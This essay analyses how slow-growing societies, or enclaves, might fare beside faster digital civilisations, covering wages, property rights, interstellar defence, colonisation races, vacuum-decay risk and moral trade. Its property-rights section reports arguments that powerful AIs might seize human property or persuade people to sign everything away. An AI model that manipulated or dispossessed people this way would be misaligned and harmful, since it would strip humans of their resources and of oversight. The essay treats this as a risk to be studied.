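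Distance removes most of the fast side's advantage in reaction time. If the two societies live four light years apart, an exchange of messages takes eight years however fast anyone thinks. A human parliament that debates for six months lengthens the wait by only about 6 per cent. But neither side can clear up a misunderstanding quickly, and by the time a message from the fast society arrives, the government that sent it is 4,000 subjective years in that society's past.

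### Whether trade would protect the slow

A fast society might still prefer trading with a slow one to fighting it. Economists since David Ricardo have argued that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at making everything, because the gains depend on comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would.

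Suppose a machine can do 100 repairs or 1,000 drawings in a day, and a human can do one repair or two drawings. In the time each takes to do one repair, the machine could do ten drawings and the human only two. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, despite being a hundred times slower at them. If a repair sells for nine drawings, the machine's owner saves one drawing on each repair bought from the human. The human gets nine drawings for a day's work instead of two.

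Suppose that the land needed to grow one person's food could instead hold solar panels and computers that pay a rent worth 50 drawings a day. Nobody will grow food there for less, so a day's food costs at least 50 drawings. The human earns only nine, so they starve even though trade has made their labour four and a half times as valuable. Comparative advantage guarantees only that people do better by trading than they would alone with what they already have, and a person without land could not grow food alone.

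A slow enclave that owns enough land can live off it instead of relying on wages. If it has ten such plots for each member, it can farm one and rent out the other nine for 450 drawings a day, or 50 times what the member could earn by working.

Barnett makes the general argument with a standard model of production:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1.

Here Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land or anything else that investment cannot increase. Suppose that digital workers and capital both multiply by a factor k, while land and technology stay the same. Wages are then multiplied by k^(−c) and land rents by k^(1 − c). If c is 0.1 and k is a million, wages fall by about three quarters while rents rise about 250,000-fold.

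Better technology can raise wages despite this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but not forever. Barnett calculates that productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, competition can push wages down to the cost of a digital worker's energy, which may be much less than the cost of a human's food. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years of 2025, and a two in three chance within a century.

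People might keep paying for work because a human does it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives sport, entertainment and companionship as examples, but points out that we now keep horses mostly for pleasure, and have far fewer of them than before the car. An enclave that sold handmade goods or traditional music to billions of digital customers could do very well, but it would be unwise for every slow enclave to count on such demand.

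Critics of the idea that enclaves would trade say that a vastly superior society would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) replies that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes and finding leaks. She estimates that a colony of a million could clean a small cafeteria's floor for about $5 a day in food. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, and they probably couldn't keep a promise. If ants could understand the offer, both sides would gain even from "leave the house and we won't kill you".

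A thousandfold difference in speed would not recreate this barrier, since a faster civilisation could talk to us through slow envoys. But Grace accepts that machines may eventually do everything humans can, whereas ants can still do things we can't. A slow enclave would then have little to sell except its property and its willingness to move. How much it could charge for moving would depend on how hard it would be to remove by force.

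### Whether property outlasts usefulness

A slow enclave that lives off what it owns needs its neighbours to respect its property long after they stop needing its labour. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), argue that humans and AIs could escape a destructive conflict if AIs could own property and make contracts, because many small trades would make peace worth more than war. Their argument assumes AIs will want to buy human labour.

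In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi drops that assumption and imagines humans who live entirely on rents and dividends. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution, and Alaska could not defend itself. His main answer is that everyone else would fear losing their property next and would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Digital minds that depended on the same system of property as humans would have a similar reason to leave human property alone.

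In *48*, an interview with Assadi on the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) objects that useful minds could rob those who produce nothing without fearing for themselves, because the line between producing something and producing nothing is an obvious place to stop. Assadi replies that today's useful minds expect newer ones to make them obsolete, after which they too will live on their savings. Filan notes that this depends on AI continuing to improve. In an old civilisation that had discovered everything, nobody would become obsolete in this way, so the protection of savings might disappear when the slow had depended on it for longest. Hanson's ageing ems would still have a reason to protect savings, because they retire even if technology stands still.

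Filan also worries that one theft could set off others. If each of a thousand powerful AIs independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to seize property, the chance that at least one tries is more than 99 per cent, and each theft gives the rest less reason to defend property. Assadi suggests that the other AIs might police such thieves to protect the system. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He expects some wars and confiscations in either case.

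The post *On owning galaxies* is much more pessimistic. It argues that property always rests on somebody's power to defend it, and that AIs could respect one another's claims without respecting ours. They might not need to break the law, since they could be clever enough to persuade us to sign everything away. In the discussion, Scott Alexander replies that if AIs keep following the instructions and laws people gave them, the new economy may grow out of the old one without a break, and money could keep its value. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that private ownership would survive indefinitely on the scale of galaxies, given how insecure it is even on Earth.

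Alexander's reply and Assadi's argument both work best within a single society. Assadi observes that the far more sophisticated Amazon does not rob the man selling ice cream on the beach, because both operate under the same law. An enclave may share no courts with its neighbours. Its position could be closer to that of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, who had been isolated for about 12,000 years when Europeans arrived. Colonists killed many of them and sent the survivors to a penal settlement, where most died. Assadi considers this the clearest case in which taking everything was rational for the stronger side, and attributes it to a huge gap in technology and the lack of any shared system of property or authority to bargain with.

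Partial seizure seems more likely than total seizure. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed far less land than hunting, and to give up most of the land this freed in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi thinks this was economically rational but unjust. A fast society could make a slow enclave a similar offer, with compact homes and better technology in return for nine tenths of its star's light. The members might end up richer, but those whose way of life needed forests or open plains would lose it.

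Slow people could also lose their property legally. Bostrom warns that powerful groups could influence governments to pass laws in their favour, which is especially dangerous for slow people who live under a fast society's rules. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that a society has less incentive to care about people once machines can replace their labour, so such laws might meet little resistance.

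If property does remain secure, the kind of property matters. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out that an ordinary house would gain little value from an automated economy, while shares in the firms that drive growth would gain a great deal. Without thinking any faster or giving up any of its festivals, a slow enclave could invest one per cent of its wealth in an economy that doubled every month. If its returns matched that growth, the investment would exceed the enclave's entire original wealth within seven months.

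An enclave would still have to save as much as its neighbours to keep its share. Trammell adds that poor countries could no longer catch up by putting underused workers to better use, so their incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. An enclave that entered this period with little property would probably stay relatively poor, even if nobody took its property.

### Four conditions for being overtaken

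A slow enclave can lose first place in wealth and still keep everything it has. For a fast society to take control of resources that the slow one has or wants, some of these conditions must hold:

1. **Contested resources.** Both societies want the same land, energy or stars. A fast society that was content with its own star would be no threat to a neighbour, however rich it became.
2. **Room to grow.** Physics does not yet limit the fast society's growth, so its lead can compound. Beren, a blogger who writes about worlds with many AIs, adds that the time a leader needs to double its abilities must be much shorter than its lead over its rivals. Otherwise they start the same process before it has pulled far ahead.
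3. **Weak property rights.** The fast society can take what belongs to others without losing the trust of partners it needs or facing punishment. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that punishing violations afterwards becomes far harder across cosmic distances.
4. **Cheap attack.** Seizing a defended territory takes less than it is worth to the attacker.

The first two conditions are enough for the slow enclave to lose its share of unclaimed territory, because the fast society can get there first without robbing anyone. The enclave would lose what it already has only if the third and fourth conditions were also met, because either secure property or a strong defence would be enough to protect it.

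The second condition may not last long. Suppose a fast society begins by using a billionth of its star's light. If it doubles its use every month, it will need all of the light within two and a half years. Even light takes four years to reach the next star, so monthly doubling has to stop before the first ship arrives.

From then on, growth depends on how fast ships fly. Territory that expands at a steady speed in every direction doubles in volume each time its radius grows by 26 per cent. After a thousand years of expansion, the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. A society that thinks at human speed can expand just as quickly if it has equally good ships.

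What remains of the fast society's advantage is its head start. Suppose two societies live D light years apart, both send out ships at a fraction v of light speed, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If the slower one launches T years later, its share of distant space is

share = ½ × (1 − vT/D),

or nothing if vT is greater than D. Take ships that fly at half the speed of light. For neighbours four light years apart, a delay of four years cuts the slower society's share from a half to a quarter, and a delay of eight years leaves it with only its home system. If the two were a thousand light years apart, the same eight-year delay would cost it less than half of one per cent. Speed is therefore most dangerous to a slow enclave at the very beginning, and when the fast society lives next door.

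Once all the stars have owners, running minds faster doesn't produce more years of experience. A star gives off a fixed amount of energy, and each year of experience uses about the same amount at any speed, so an owner who runs its minds a thousand times faster can run only a thousandth as many. A slower neighbour with an equal star and equally efficient hardware could support just as many years of experience.

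## Distance, defence and the race for unclaimed resources

A slow-growing enclave can keep living off its own star only while its faster-growing neighbours cannot take that star. The argument that competition erodes values depends on faster-growing enclaves ending up in control of what slower ones own. That may not happen between stars, because an attacker has to cross tens of trillions of kilometres to fight a defender who is already at home.

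Distance helps an enclave defend the territory it already has much more than it helps it claim stars nobody owns yet. Whoever reaches those stars first can take them without a fight, so an enclave could be perfectly secure and still end up with almost nothing beyond its original borders.

### Why a star might be easier to hold than to take

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons to expect defence dominance between stars, though it notes that there seems to be no standard treatment of the question. First, distance slows trade and communication, which gives enclaves fewer reasons to attack, and it makes attacks require more resources. Some people similarly attribute the small number of wars between South American states to terrain that is hard to cross. Second, a defender could surround its system with a cloud of dust, which would almost certainly destroy any ship arriving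 at close to the speed of light.

Dust is dangerous because of the ship's own speed. A ship at 99 per cent of light speed that hit a one-milligram grain would release as much energy as 130 tonnes of TNT. At such speeds, even the thin gas between the stars would hit the front of a ship as intense radiation and ruin unshielded electronics within minutes, according to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020). A magnetic field alone would not protect the ship, because some of the gas has no electric charge.

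An attacker could fly more slowly, but the defender would then have longer to prepare. If the defender sees the launch, it gets

warning = D × (1/v − 1) years,

where D is the distance in light years and v is the attacker's speed as a fraction of light speed. For an attack from four light years away, the trade-off looks like this:

| Speed of attack | Warning | Energy from hitting a one-milligram grain |
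|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 396 years | 1 kg of TNT |
| 10% | 36 years | 110 kg |
| 50% | 4 years | 3 tonnes |
| 99% | 15 days | 130 tonnes |

The attacker also has to plan with old information. Suppose it lives 100 light years away and its ships fly at half the speed of light. It sees the target as it was a century ago, and the ships need two centuries to get there, so the defences they meet could be 300 years newer than the ones they were built to beat. News of the result then takes another century to reach home.

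The defender has a star's energy and whole planets of raw material within reach. It can replace a smashed solar panel on the spot, while the attacker has to bring everything it uses.

### Why attack might still succeed

Anyone who controls a whole star could move weapons between stars using very little of its energy. Accelerating a million tonnes to a tenth of light speed takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. Waste and the fuel for braking could multiply this many times, and the total would still be a tiny fraction of the star's output.

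A weapon that only has to destroy things doesn't need to brake. One kilogram at 99 per cent of light speed carries the energy of a 130-megatonne bomb. The star would survive, so an attacker could wreck everything around it and send settlers later.

*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations, assumes that no defence works every time. But it points out that habitats on the edge of a system might survive a first strike, and that the victims might already have sent out colony ships. The attacker would then face survivors with good reason to want revenge. The paper also stresses that nobody can check a distant civilisation's promises without visiting it, so two peaceful enclaves might each build weapons out of fear of the other.

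An attack could also come as a surprise. A laser beam travels as fast as any signal that it has been fired, so its target gets no warning. Ord shows that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light has already come halfway to a distant observer by the time the observer can first see it. At 99 per cent of light speed, it has come 99 per cent of the way. It could stay hidden until it arrived by delaying any activity visible from far away.

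The strength of a defence may depend on who is defending. Digital minds can keep copies of themselves in many places, and radiation that damaged only some of their computers could kill every biological human in a system. New settlements are also vulnerable because they have no dust cloud and hardly any industry.

*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, a post about dangers to a galactic civilisation, argues that basic physics probably favours defence, but that the size of the advantage matters and is hard to pin down. Suppose an attacker has to spend k times as much as the defender to win, and the defender spends a fraction d of what its system is worth. Attacking for profit makes no sense if

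k × d > 1.

If k is 20, a defender can deter a greedy attacker, however rich, by spending a little over 5 per cent of the system's worth. An attacker who wants to win whatever it has to spend needs only enough wealth to overcome the defence. After 500 years, the festival enclave's neighbour was 131 times as rich as the enclave and could overcome that same defence with less than 1 per cent of its wealth. A slow enclave is therefore much safer from greedy neighbours than from fanatical ones.

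### How far the Andaman precedent carries

Assadi's historical example of strong defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands, whose foragers kept their way of life while farmers had no ships that could reach them. The islanders were safe without having to defeat a stronger attacker, but only until other people built better ships, and they had no influence over when that happened. The Aboriginal Tasmanians lost the same protection when Europeans landed. One Andamanese group still lives apart on North Sentinel Island, partly because the Indian government bans outsiders from approaching. Enclaves with no authority above them could not count on such protection.

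Starships could improve as ocean-going ships did, although the speed of light limits how much. The Andamans are good evidence that a way of life can last for thousands of years while nobody able to displace it can reach it, but they offer no evidence that a weak community can keep its land once a strong one arrives.

Assadi adds that even with a strong defensive advantage, people may have to give up consumption now to reach a secure position later, as in Shulman's plan to expand first and start living well once the race is over. It is uncertain whether they would be willing to do this.

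### Isolation by cosmic expansion

The expansion of space could eventually make it impossible for any ship to travel between galaxy groups. Ord calls the period after they lose contact, about 150 billion years from now, the era of isolation. A war or disaster in one group could not then spread to another, and Ord suggests that each settlement might have much more freedom in how it runs itself.

An enclave of digital minds could still have most of its history ahead of it at that point. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe keeps getting colder. Ord calculates that the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation in 500 billion years as it can today. This is an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works in such cold. But if even a small part of that gain is achievable, an enclave that stored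 its energy and survived until the era of isolation could spend nearly all of its history out of reach of other galaxy groups.

Isolation would not separate enclaves within the same group of galaxies, so a thousand enclaves in the Milky Way would still be neighbours. Light could cross the Milky Way about 1.5 million times before the era of isolation begins, so enclaves would have plenty of time to compete. If competition had eroded the values of everyone in a group by then, isolation would protect only what was left of those values.

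The forecast also depends on dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the accelerating expansion. If dark energy thinned out fast enough as space grew, a civilisation could travel any distance and would eventually meet others on every side. If dark energy became denser instead, expansion could tear apart galaxies, then planets and finally atoms, and patient enclaves would have much less time than they had planned for.

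### Why anyone would hurry

An enclave with the universe to itself would have little reason to rush. By Ord's estimate, waiting a million years before setting out would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, waiting 100 million years about 2 per cent, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. A million-year delay would be well worth it if it made the ships even slightly faster or the colonies slightly better.

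Rivals change this calculation. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers a young civilisation that can already see another one expanding. The newcomer will almost always get less space than it would have had alone, even if the other civilisation is extremely far away, because their domains eventually meet at a boundary. Faster ships help the newcomer only up to a point.

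### Hanson's wildfire

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models how such a race affects its participants. In the model, colonists send out "seeds", ships that each try to settle an "oasis", such as a star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds, most of which are lost on the way.

In Hanson's model, the first seed to land on an empty oasis gets it, because he doubts anyone could enforce property rights against ships moving at a large fraction of light speed. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists vary in what they want, and that the race has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. He leaves out differences in how hard oases are to defend.

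The average number of new colonies that each colony at the front could found is

G = N / A,

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive. The front moves at the highest speed for which G is at least 1. If G were higher, some colonists could launch a little earlier, have fewer surviving offspring and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. Enormous growth at each oasis therefore goes entirely into replacing the seeds that die between oases.

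This leaves colonies little slack. Suppose that a new colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every year, that one seed in 1,024 survives, and that each flight covers 10 light years at half the speed of light. The colony takes 10 years to grow enough resources for 1,024 seeds, and the flight takes 20, so the front advances 10 light years every 30 years. Colonies that spend one extra year per generation on festivals advance 10 light years every 31 years. After 90,000 years they are nearly a thousand light years behind, and their rivals have had first pick of every star in between.

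Selection favours colonists who care mainly about staying at the front. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they try to catch up and have no interest in building stable, long-lasting civilisations.

In this model, no enclave conquers another. Values erode only through competition for empty stars, so they would erode even if defence were much easier than attack. An enclave with a perfect defence could stay at home and keep its way of life, but most people in the settled universe would descend from those who had given up theirs.

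But what the first wave of settlers leaves behind could be valuable. Hanson suggests that this wave might ignore most starlight, because building enough collectors to capture it would take too long to be worthwhile. A slower wave with different values could live on what remained. If it started from the same place and moved at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it could reach about half as much space. Hanson says these slower waves are perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis.

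*Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, raises a different objection. Selection needs many generations, and Hanson's colonists go through many because they make short hops. A civilisation that sent probes directly to very distant targets would go through few generations and use limited resources. But this plan is not designed for maximum speed, so competition within the civilisation might still push it towards another.

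In a mailing-list exchange in March 1998, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between regions, which might leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, since each region would fear falling too far behind its neighbours, but he had not modelled the question. The answer matters a great deal for an enclave universe. If the pressure applies only at the borders, an enclave surrounded by friendly territory could live as it liked while its allies at the border raced.

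Hanson (2008) later argued that the mix of personalities on the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They would have to agree on who gets which stars before the ships leave, because nobody can catch the ships afterwards.

### A first division that could last indefinitely

The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that if defence is dominant, the final distribution of star systems would depend heavily on how the race first divided them, even after sales and gifts.

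MacAskill considers several ways to make that first division. Under "finders keepers", the stars would go to whoever had the most power when settlement began. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A more principled procedure might be fairer, but a mistake in its design could last as long as the division did.

This division is about the best outcome that an enclave receiving a share could hope for. A community with one in every thousand star systems could devote as much of its resources as it liked to festivals and still hold the same share a billion years later. A community that missed the division, or formed after it, would have to get territory from an existing owner.

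The division is vulnerable because defence might not stay dominant, and a single breakthrough in attack could undo it. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. Defence would have to stay dominant through every new invention until nothing important was left to invent, and still be dominant then.

The first division might also come surprisingly soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Sun gives off enough energy in under a minute to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of light speed, which is about one probe for every two galaxies within reach. That is the minimum for acceleration alone, and slowing down on arrival would take more. Still, energy is unlikely to be the main constraint once a civilisation has industry in space.

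### Three stages of competition

Powers compete first for the resources of the Earth, then the Solar System, then the galaxy. One power might win before anyone leaves for other stars.

On Earth, a small lead in AI could become a decisive one if AI speeds up its own development. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others, even if no small group takes over. A world government that could keep power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty.

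If nobody wins on Earth, the next resource to compete for is the Sun's energy. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a company that collected a thousandth of it would have about two million times as much as the whole planet receives. Its collectors could power the factories that built more collectors, so a lead would grow quickly. If capacity doubled every year, a five-year head start would mean 32 times as much energy. Collectors close to the Sun could also shade those farther out. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, the leader could come to dominate everyone else without attacking anyone or making anybody poorer.

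The final stage is the race to claim other stars. A power that controlled most of the Sun's energy could launch more probes than anyone else and probably stop its rivals from launching any, so the winner of the second stage would have a good chance of winning this one too. If several powers entered with similar resources, each would find it hard to reach every star first.

An enclave universe can therefore arise only if nobody wins the first two stages or the winner decides to share. If the winner shares, the enclaves would owe their existence to a singleton, at least at first.

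### A danger that distance does not stop

An experiment in another galaxy might destroy even an enclave that no fleet could reach. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If something pushed a small region into a lower one, the change would spread at close to the speed of light, altering basic physics and destroying everything it reached. This process, called vacuum decay, is extremely unlikely to happen by itself, even over cosmic timescales. No known natural event, including the largest supernovae, comes close to triggering it, but very advanced technology might be able to.

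JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that spreading to the stars would make a galaxy-wide disaster of this kind almost inevitable, unless an extremely effective system of government prevented it. The reason is that the risks add up. If each of n enclaves has an independent chance p of destroying everything, the total risk is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

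If each enclave's risk, p, is 1 per cent, the total risk is about 10 per cent for ten enclaves, 63 per cent for a hundred and more than 99.99 per cent for a thousand. For a thousand enclaves to have a total risk of 1 per cent, p would have to be about 0.001 per cent. Even if 999 enclaves were perfectly safe and only the last had an even chance of causing a disaster, all thousand would face an even chance of destruction.

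Spreading out does protect a civilisation from local disasters, but each added enclave is also another possible source of a disaster that destroys everyone, so there may be a best number of independent enclaves. Suppose each enclave has a 50 per cent chance of destroying only itself and a 1 per cent chance of destroying everyone. The chance that at least one survives is about 50 per cent with a single enclave, peaks at 93 per cent with six, and falls to 37 per cent with a hundred. The real numbers could be completely different, but the shared danger matters more as the number of enclaves grows.

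One reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replied that civilisations could defend themselves against most of the dangers on JordanStone's list, and that the rest rely on doubtful physics. Doubt about the physics affects how the risk adds up across enclaves, as well as the size of p. Some of the risk we assign to each enclave may come from uncertainty about whether the disaster is possible at all, and the answer is the same for every enclave. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that anyone could trigger vacuum decay, a million enclaves cannot raise the total risk above 20 per cent. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, the sequel to JordanStone's post, puts the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent, which would be alarming even at the low end.

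Another reader of the post suggested that probes flying apart at close to light speed could put some of our descendants permanently beyond the reach of any one disaster. Ord's limit on how far the effects of any event can spread supports this. But their escape would not help the other enclaves in the same galaxy, and the reader accepted that most of the future's value could still be lost.

The sequel treats agreement as more promising. Enclaves could disagree about almost everything as long as none of them ran experiments that might destroy the universe, and nearly every way of life gives its followers a reason not to run them. Among a thousand enclaves, almost all would probably agree to this, but every one would have to, including any that came to believe the universe would be better off empty.

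If triggering vacuum decay took at least a star's worth of energy, enclaves could agree to limit how much energy anyone controlled and watch for large construction projects. But a neighbour ten light years away would see the work ten years late, and a well-defended enclave could ignore the neighbour's protests. Reliable prevention would probably require monitors inside every enclave from the start, and a common authority able to enforce their presence.

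## Trade, bargains and threats between enclaves with different values

Enclaves can agree not to destroy the universe because nearly all of them want it to continue. On most other matters they want different things, but that can make it easier to bargain. If a religious order cares about a particular moon and its neighbours do not, the neighbours can give up the moon in return for something they value more. An enclave that grows slowly, and so claims few stars, might still get most of what it wants this way. But anyone who knows what an enclave cares about can use that knowledge to blackmail it.

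### What enclaves could trade

Since goods are so costly to ship between stars, most trade would be in things that can travel as a signal.

Enclaves can trade information, but it is awkward to sell. A buyer cannot judge a design without seeing it, and then has no need to pay for it. The seller could send a sample first, but each round of haggling would take years. Designs would also lose their value once a civilisation had discovered every useful technology, leaving mostly art, history and news to sell.

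Enclaves could also sell promises about how they use their own territory. One might agree to leave a nebula untouched or to ban animal farming. Only the promise and the payment have to cross space, though the buyer needs a way to check that the seller keeps the promise.

The largest trades would probably be in claims on resources. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill mostly imagine people bargaining before they have settled much of space, when they could exchange options and titles to places nobody has reached. They expect such trade to stay worthwhile however advanced technology becomes, because groups will still differ. Some will want habitable planets, others will want beautiful scenery, and some will care especially about our own solar system. Some will also be more willing to wait, or to accept a risk nobody can remove, such as the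 chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse imagines two great powers, each with 10 units of resources and an even chance of seizing nearly everything. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1, or they could agree to take 5,000 each. If both value every doubling of resources equally, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), so both should much prefer to share. Once one side knows it will win, it has little reason to agree.

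A bargain like this is one way an enclave universe could begin. Tomasik (2013) similarly argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. But in Moorhouse's example the gain comes entirely from the powers' dislike of risk. A power that valued every unit equally would rate the gamble at 5,000.5 units and see no advantage in sharing. An early agreement also binds people before they have had time to work out what they want, and there would be no court above the two powers to enforce it.

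Distance rules out some trades altogether. Nobody can sell emergency help, nursing or an evening's company to a customer four light years away.

### Moral trade

Ordinary trade works because people have different tastes, skills or possessions. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes another kind, moral trade, which he defines as trade "that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views".

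In the main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about more, and both think the world is better for it.

Even people who want opposite things can trade. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to rival campaigns, their gifts roughly cancel out, and both would rather send the $2,000 to a charity they both like. Two enclaves that spend heavily on missionaries to win over the same neighbour could make a similar deal. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) models such exchanges formally and argues that well-designed ones could turn contests that one side must lose into deals that benefit both.

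A moral trade has to leave each party better off, by its own standards, than it would have been with no deal. Victoria therefore has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat (Ord calls this factual trust) and that he would have kept eating it without the deal (counterfactual trust).

People can check facts, and they can put money in escrow and lose it if they cheat. Enclaves could do the same with titles to stars, although a buyer ten light years away would learn of any cheating at least ten years late. Counterfactual trust is harder, because no inspector can observe what a seller would have done without the deal. Ord thinks it works best between friends or people of known character, over periods as short as a year, but enclaves would often be strangers making promises meant to last thousands of years.

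Moral trade can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse.

An enclave's morality affects how well it can trade. A community that would never break a promise is a safer partner than one that would break it whenever the results seemed better, so strict honesty might attract trade that partly offsets its disadvantages. But no payment will persuade a community to do what its rules absolutely forbid.

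### A bargain over near and distant stars

Suppose a group of traditionalists cares only about the nearest 1 per cent of all resources, because it wants Earth and its surroundings to stay as they are. A group of utilitarians values all resources equally, because it wants to create as many happy lives as possible. If they split everything in half, including the nearest 1 per cent, each group gets 50 per cent of what it wants.

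The traditionalists now own half of the distant resources, which they have no use for, and offer to swap them for the utilitarians' half of the nearby ones. After the swap, the traditionalists have 100 per cent of what they want and the utilitarians have 99 per cent. The utilitarians could hold out for better terms, since the traditionalists would give up their distant claims for very little, but keeping their nearby half would gain them at most another half a per cent.

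Even if the traditionalists owned only 2 per cent of each region, rather than half, they could offer all their distant resources for the rest of the nearby ones, giving about two units for each one they received. They would still get 100 per cent of what they wanted, and the utilitarians' share of all resources would rise from 98 to 99 per cent. An enclave whose share has shrunk can therefore still buy everything its members care about, if its faster-growing neighbours respect its property and mostly want something else.

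Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia, and utilitarians do as they like with every other galaxy within reach. Both groups get a future that is nearly as good as possible by their own standards, even if one group started out much smaller than the other.

### Stratified utopia

*Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) describes a whole future based on this bargain. Nardo calls values "mundane" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them and they concern people, places and times close to us, as with raising children or going to parties. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total well-being, can always be advanced with more resources and apply equally everywhere. In a stratified utopia, mundane values govern Earth and its surroundings, while exotic values govern distant galaxies and the far future.

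The result is a series of shells around Earth that grow stranger with distance. The innermost is our world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Farther out, people live for centuries, and farther still they live in simulations. The outermost shells might contain nothing we would recognise as a mind.

Nardo's prediction has four premises, each with a rough probability:

1. Resources go to whoever values them most (75 per cent).
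2. Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place (50 per cent).
3. They still want different resources at that time (45 per cent).
4. The division lasts (30 per cent).

Multiplying the four gives about 5 per cent.

Nardo thinks many arrangements could satisfy the first premise. Markets and negotiations would lead to the swap directly. A dictator who held both kinds of value would choose it. Even a war might produce it, since each side would fight hardest for the resources it most wanted.

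The second premise would fail if one set of values dominated, or if badly designed AIs with unlimited goals of their own bid up the price of stars. The third would fail if mundane values became more ambitious. Someone with modest wants might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would compete for distant galaxies. Competition could also eliminate modest values before anyone divides the resources. The fourth premise depends heavily on defence dominance. If secure borders raised that premise's probability from 30 to 80 per cent, the overall estimate would rise to about 14 per cent.

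In the discussion of the essay, one reader objected that Nardo had started with an attractive future and then looked for reasons to expect it. Nardo agreed that this was fair. The reader thought a war over values would more likely end with one winner taking everything.

The same reader pointed out that some people's ideals are intolerable to others. One person may see wild nature as a hell of suffering, while another sees life in an environment managed by machines as a kind of torture. Nardo replied that people who want to abolish wild suffering usually care about its scale, so distant galaxies would matter to them far more than Earth. That might settle a dispute over Earth's forests, but not one over whether to plant forests across a distant galaxy. Nardo also conceded that separation can't resolve disputes over a single holy place. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple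 in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were removed to make room for it.

Another reader of *Stratified Utopia* argued that the real division is between people who care about their own surroundings and people who care about the long term. Someone with ordinary values may want vast numbers of happy, recognisably human descendants in distant galaxies. Many such groups would then compete for the outer shells. This is the most damaging objection for an enclave universe, because the swap settles only who gets the small region around Earth and gives these groups no way to divide the other 99 per cent.

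### When both sides want everything

The utilitarians and traditionalists could trade because the traditionalists wanted so little. Now suppose two enclaves each want as many galaxies as they can get, and value each extra one as much as the last. One wants galaxies full of bliss and the other wants them full of freedom. Neither owns anything it would give up for little in return.

The two enclaves can gain only by finding a hybrid, a way to use the same resources for both purposes. Suppose one values bliss and the other freedom, and a society with both would give each enclave a fraction h of the value it would get from a society designed for its purpose alone. Building that society everywhere gives each enclave h, while splitting the resources equally gives each one half, so the hybrid is worthwhile only if h is more than one half.

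| What the two parties want | Equal split | Best bargain |
|---|---|---|
| One wants the nearest 1%, the other wants everything | 50% and 50% | 100% and 99% |
| Both want everything, and a hybrid gives each 80% | 50% and 50% | 80% and 80% |
| Both want everything, and a hybrid gives each 40% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

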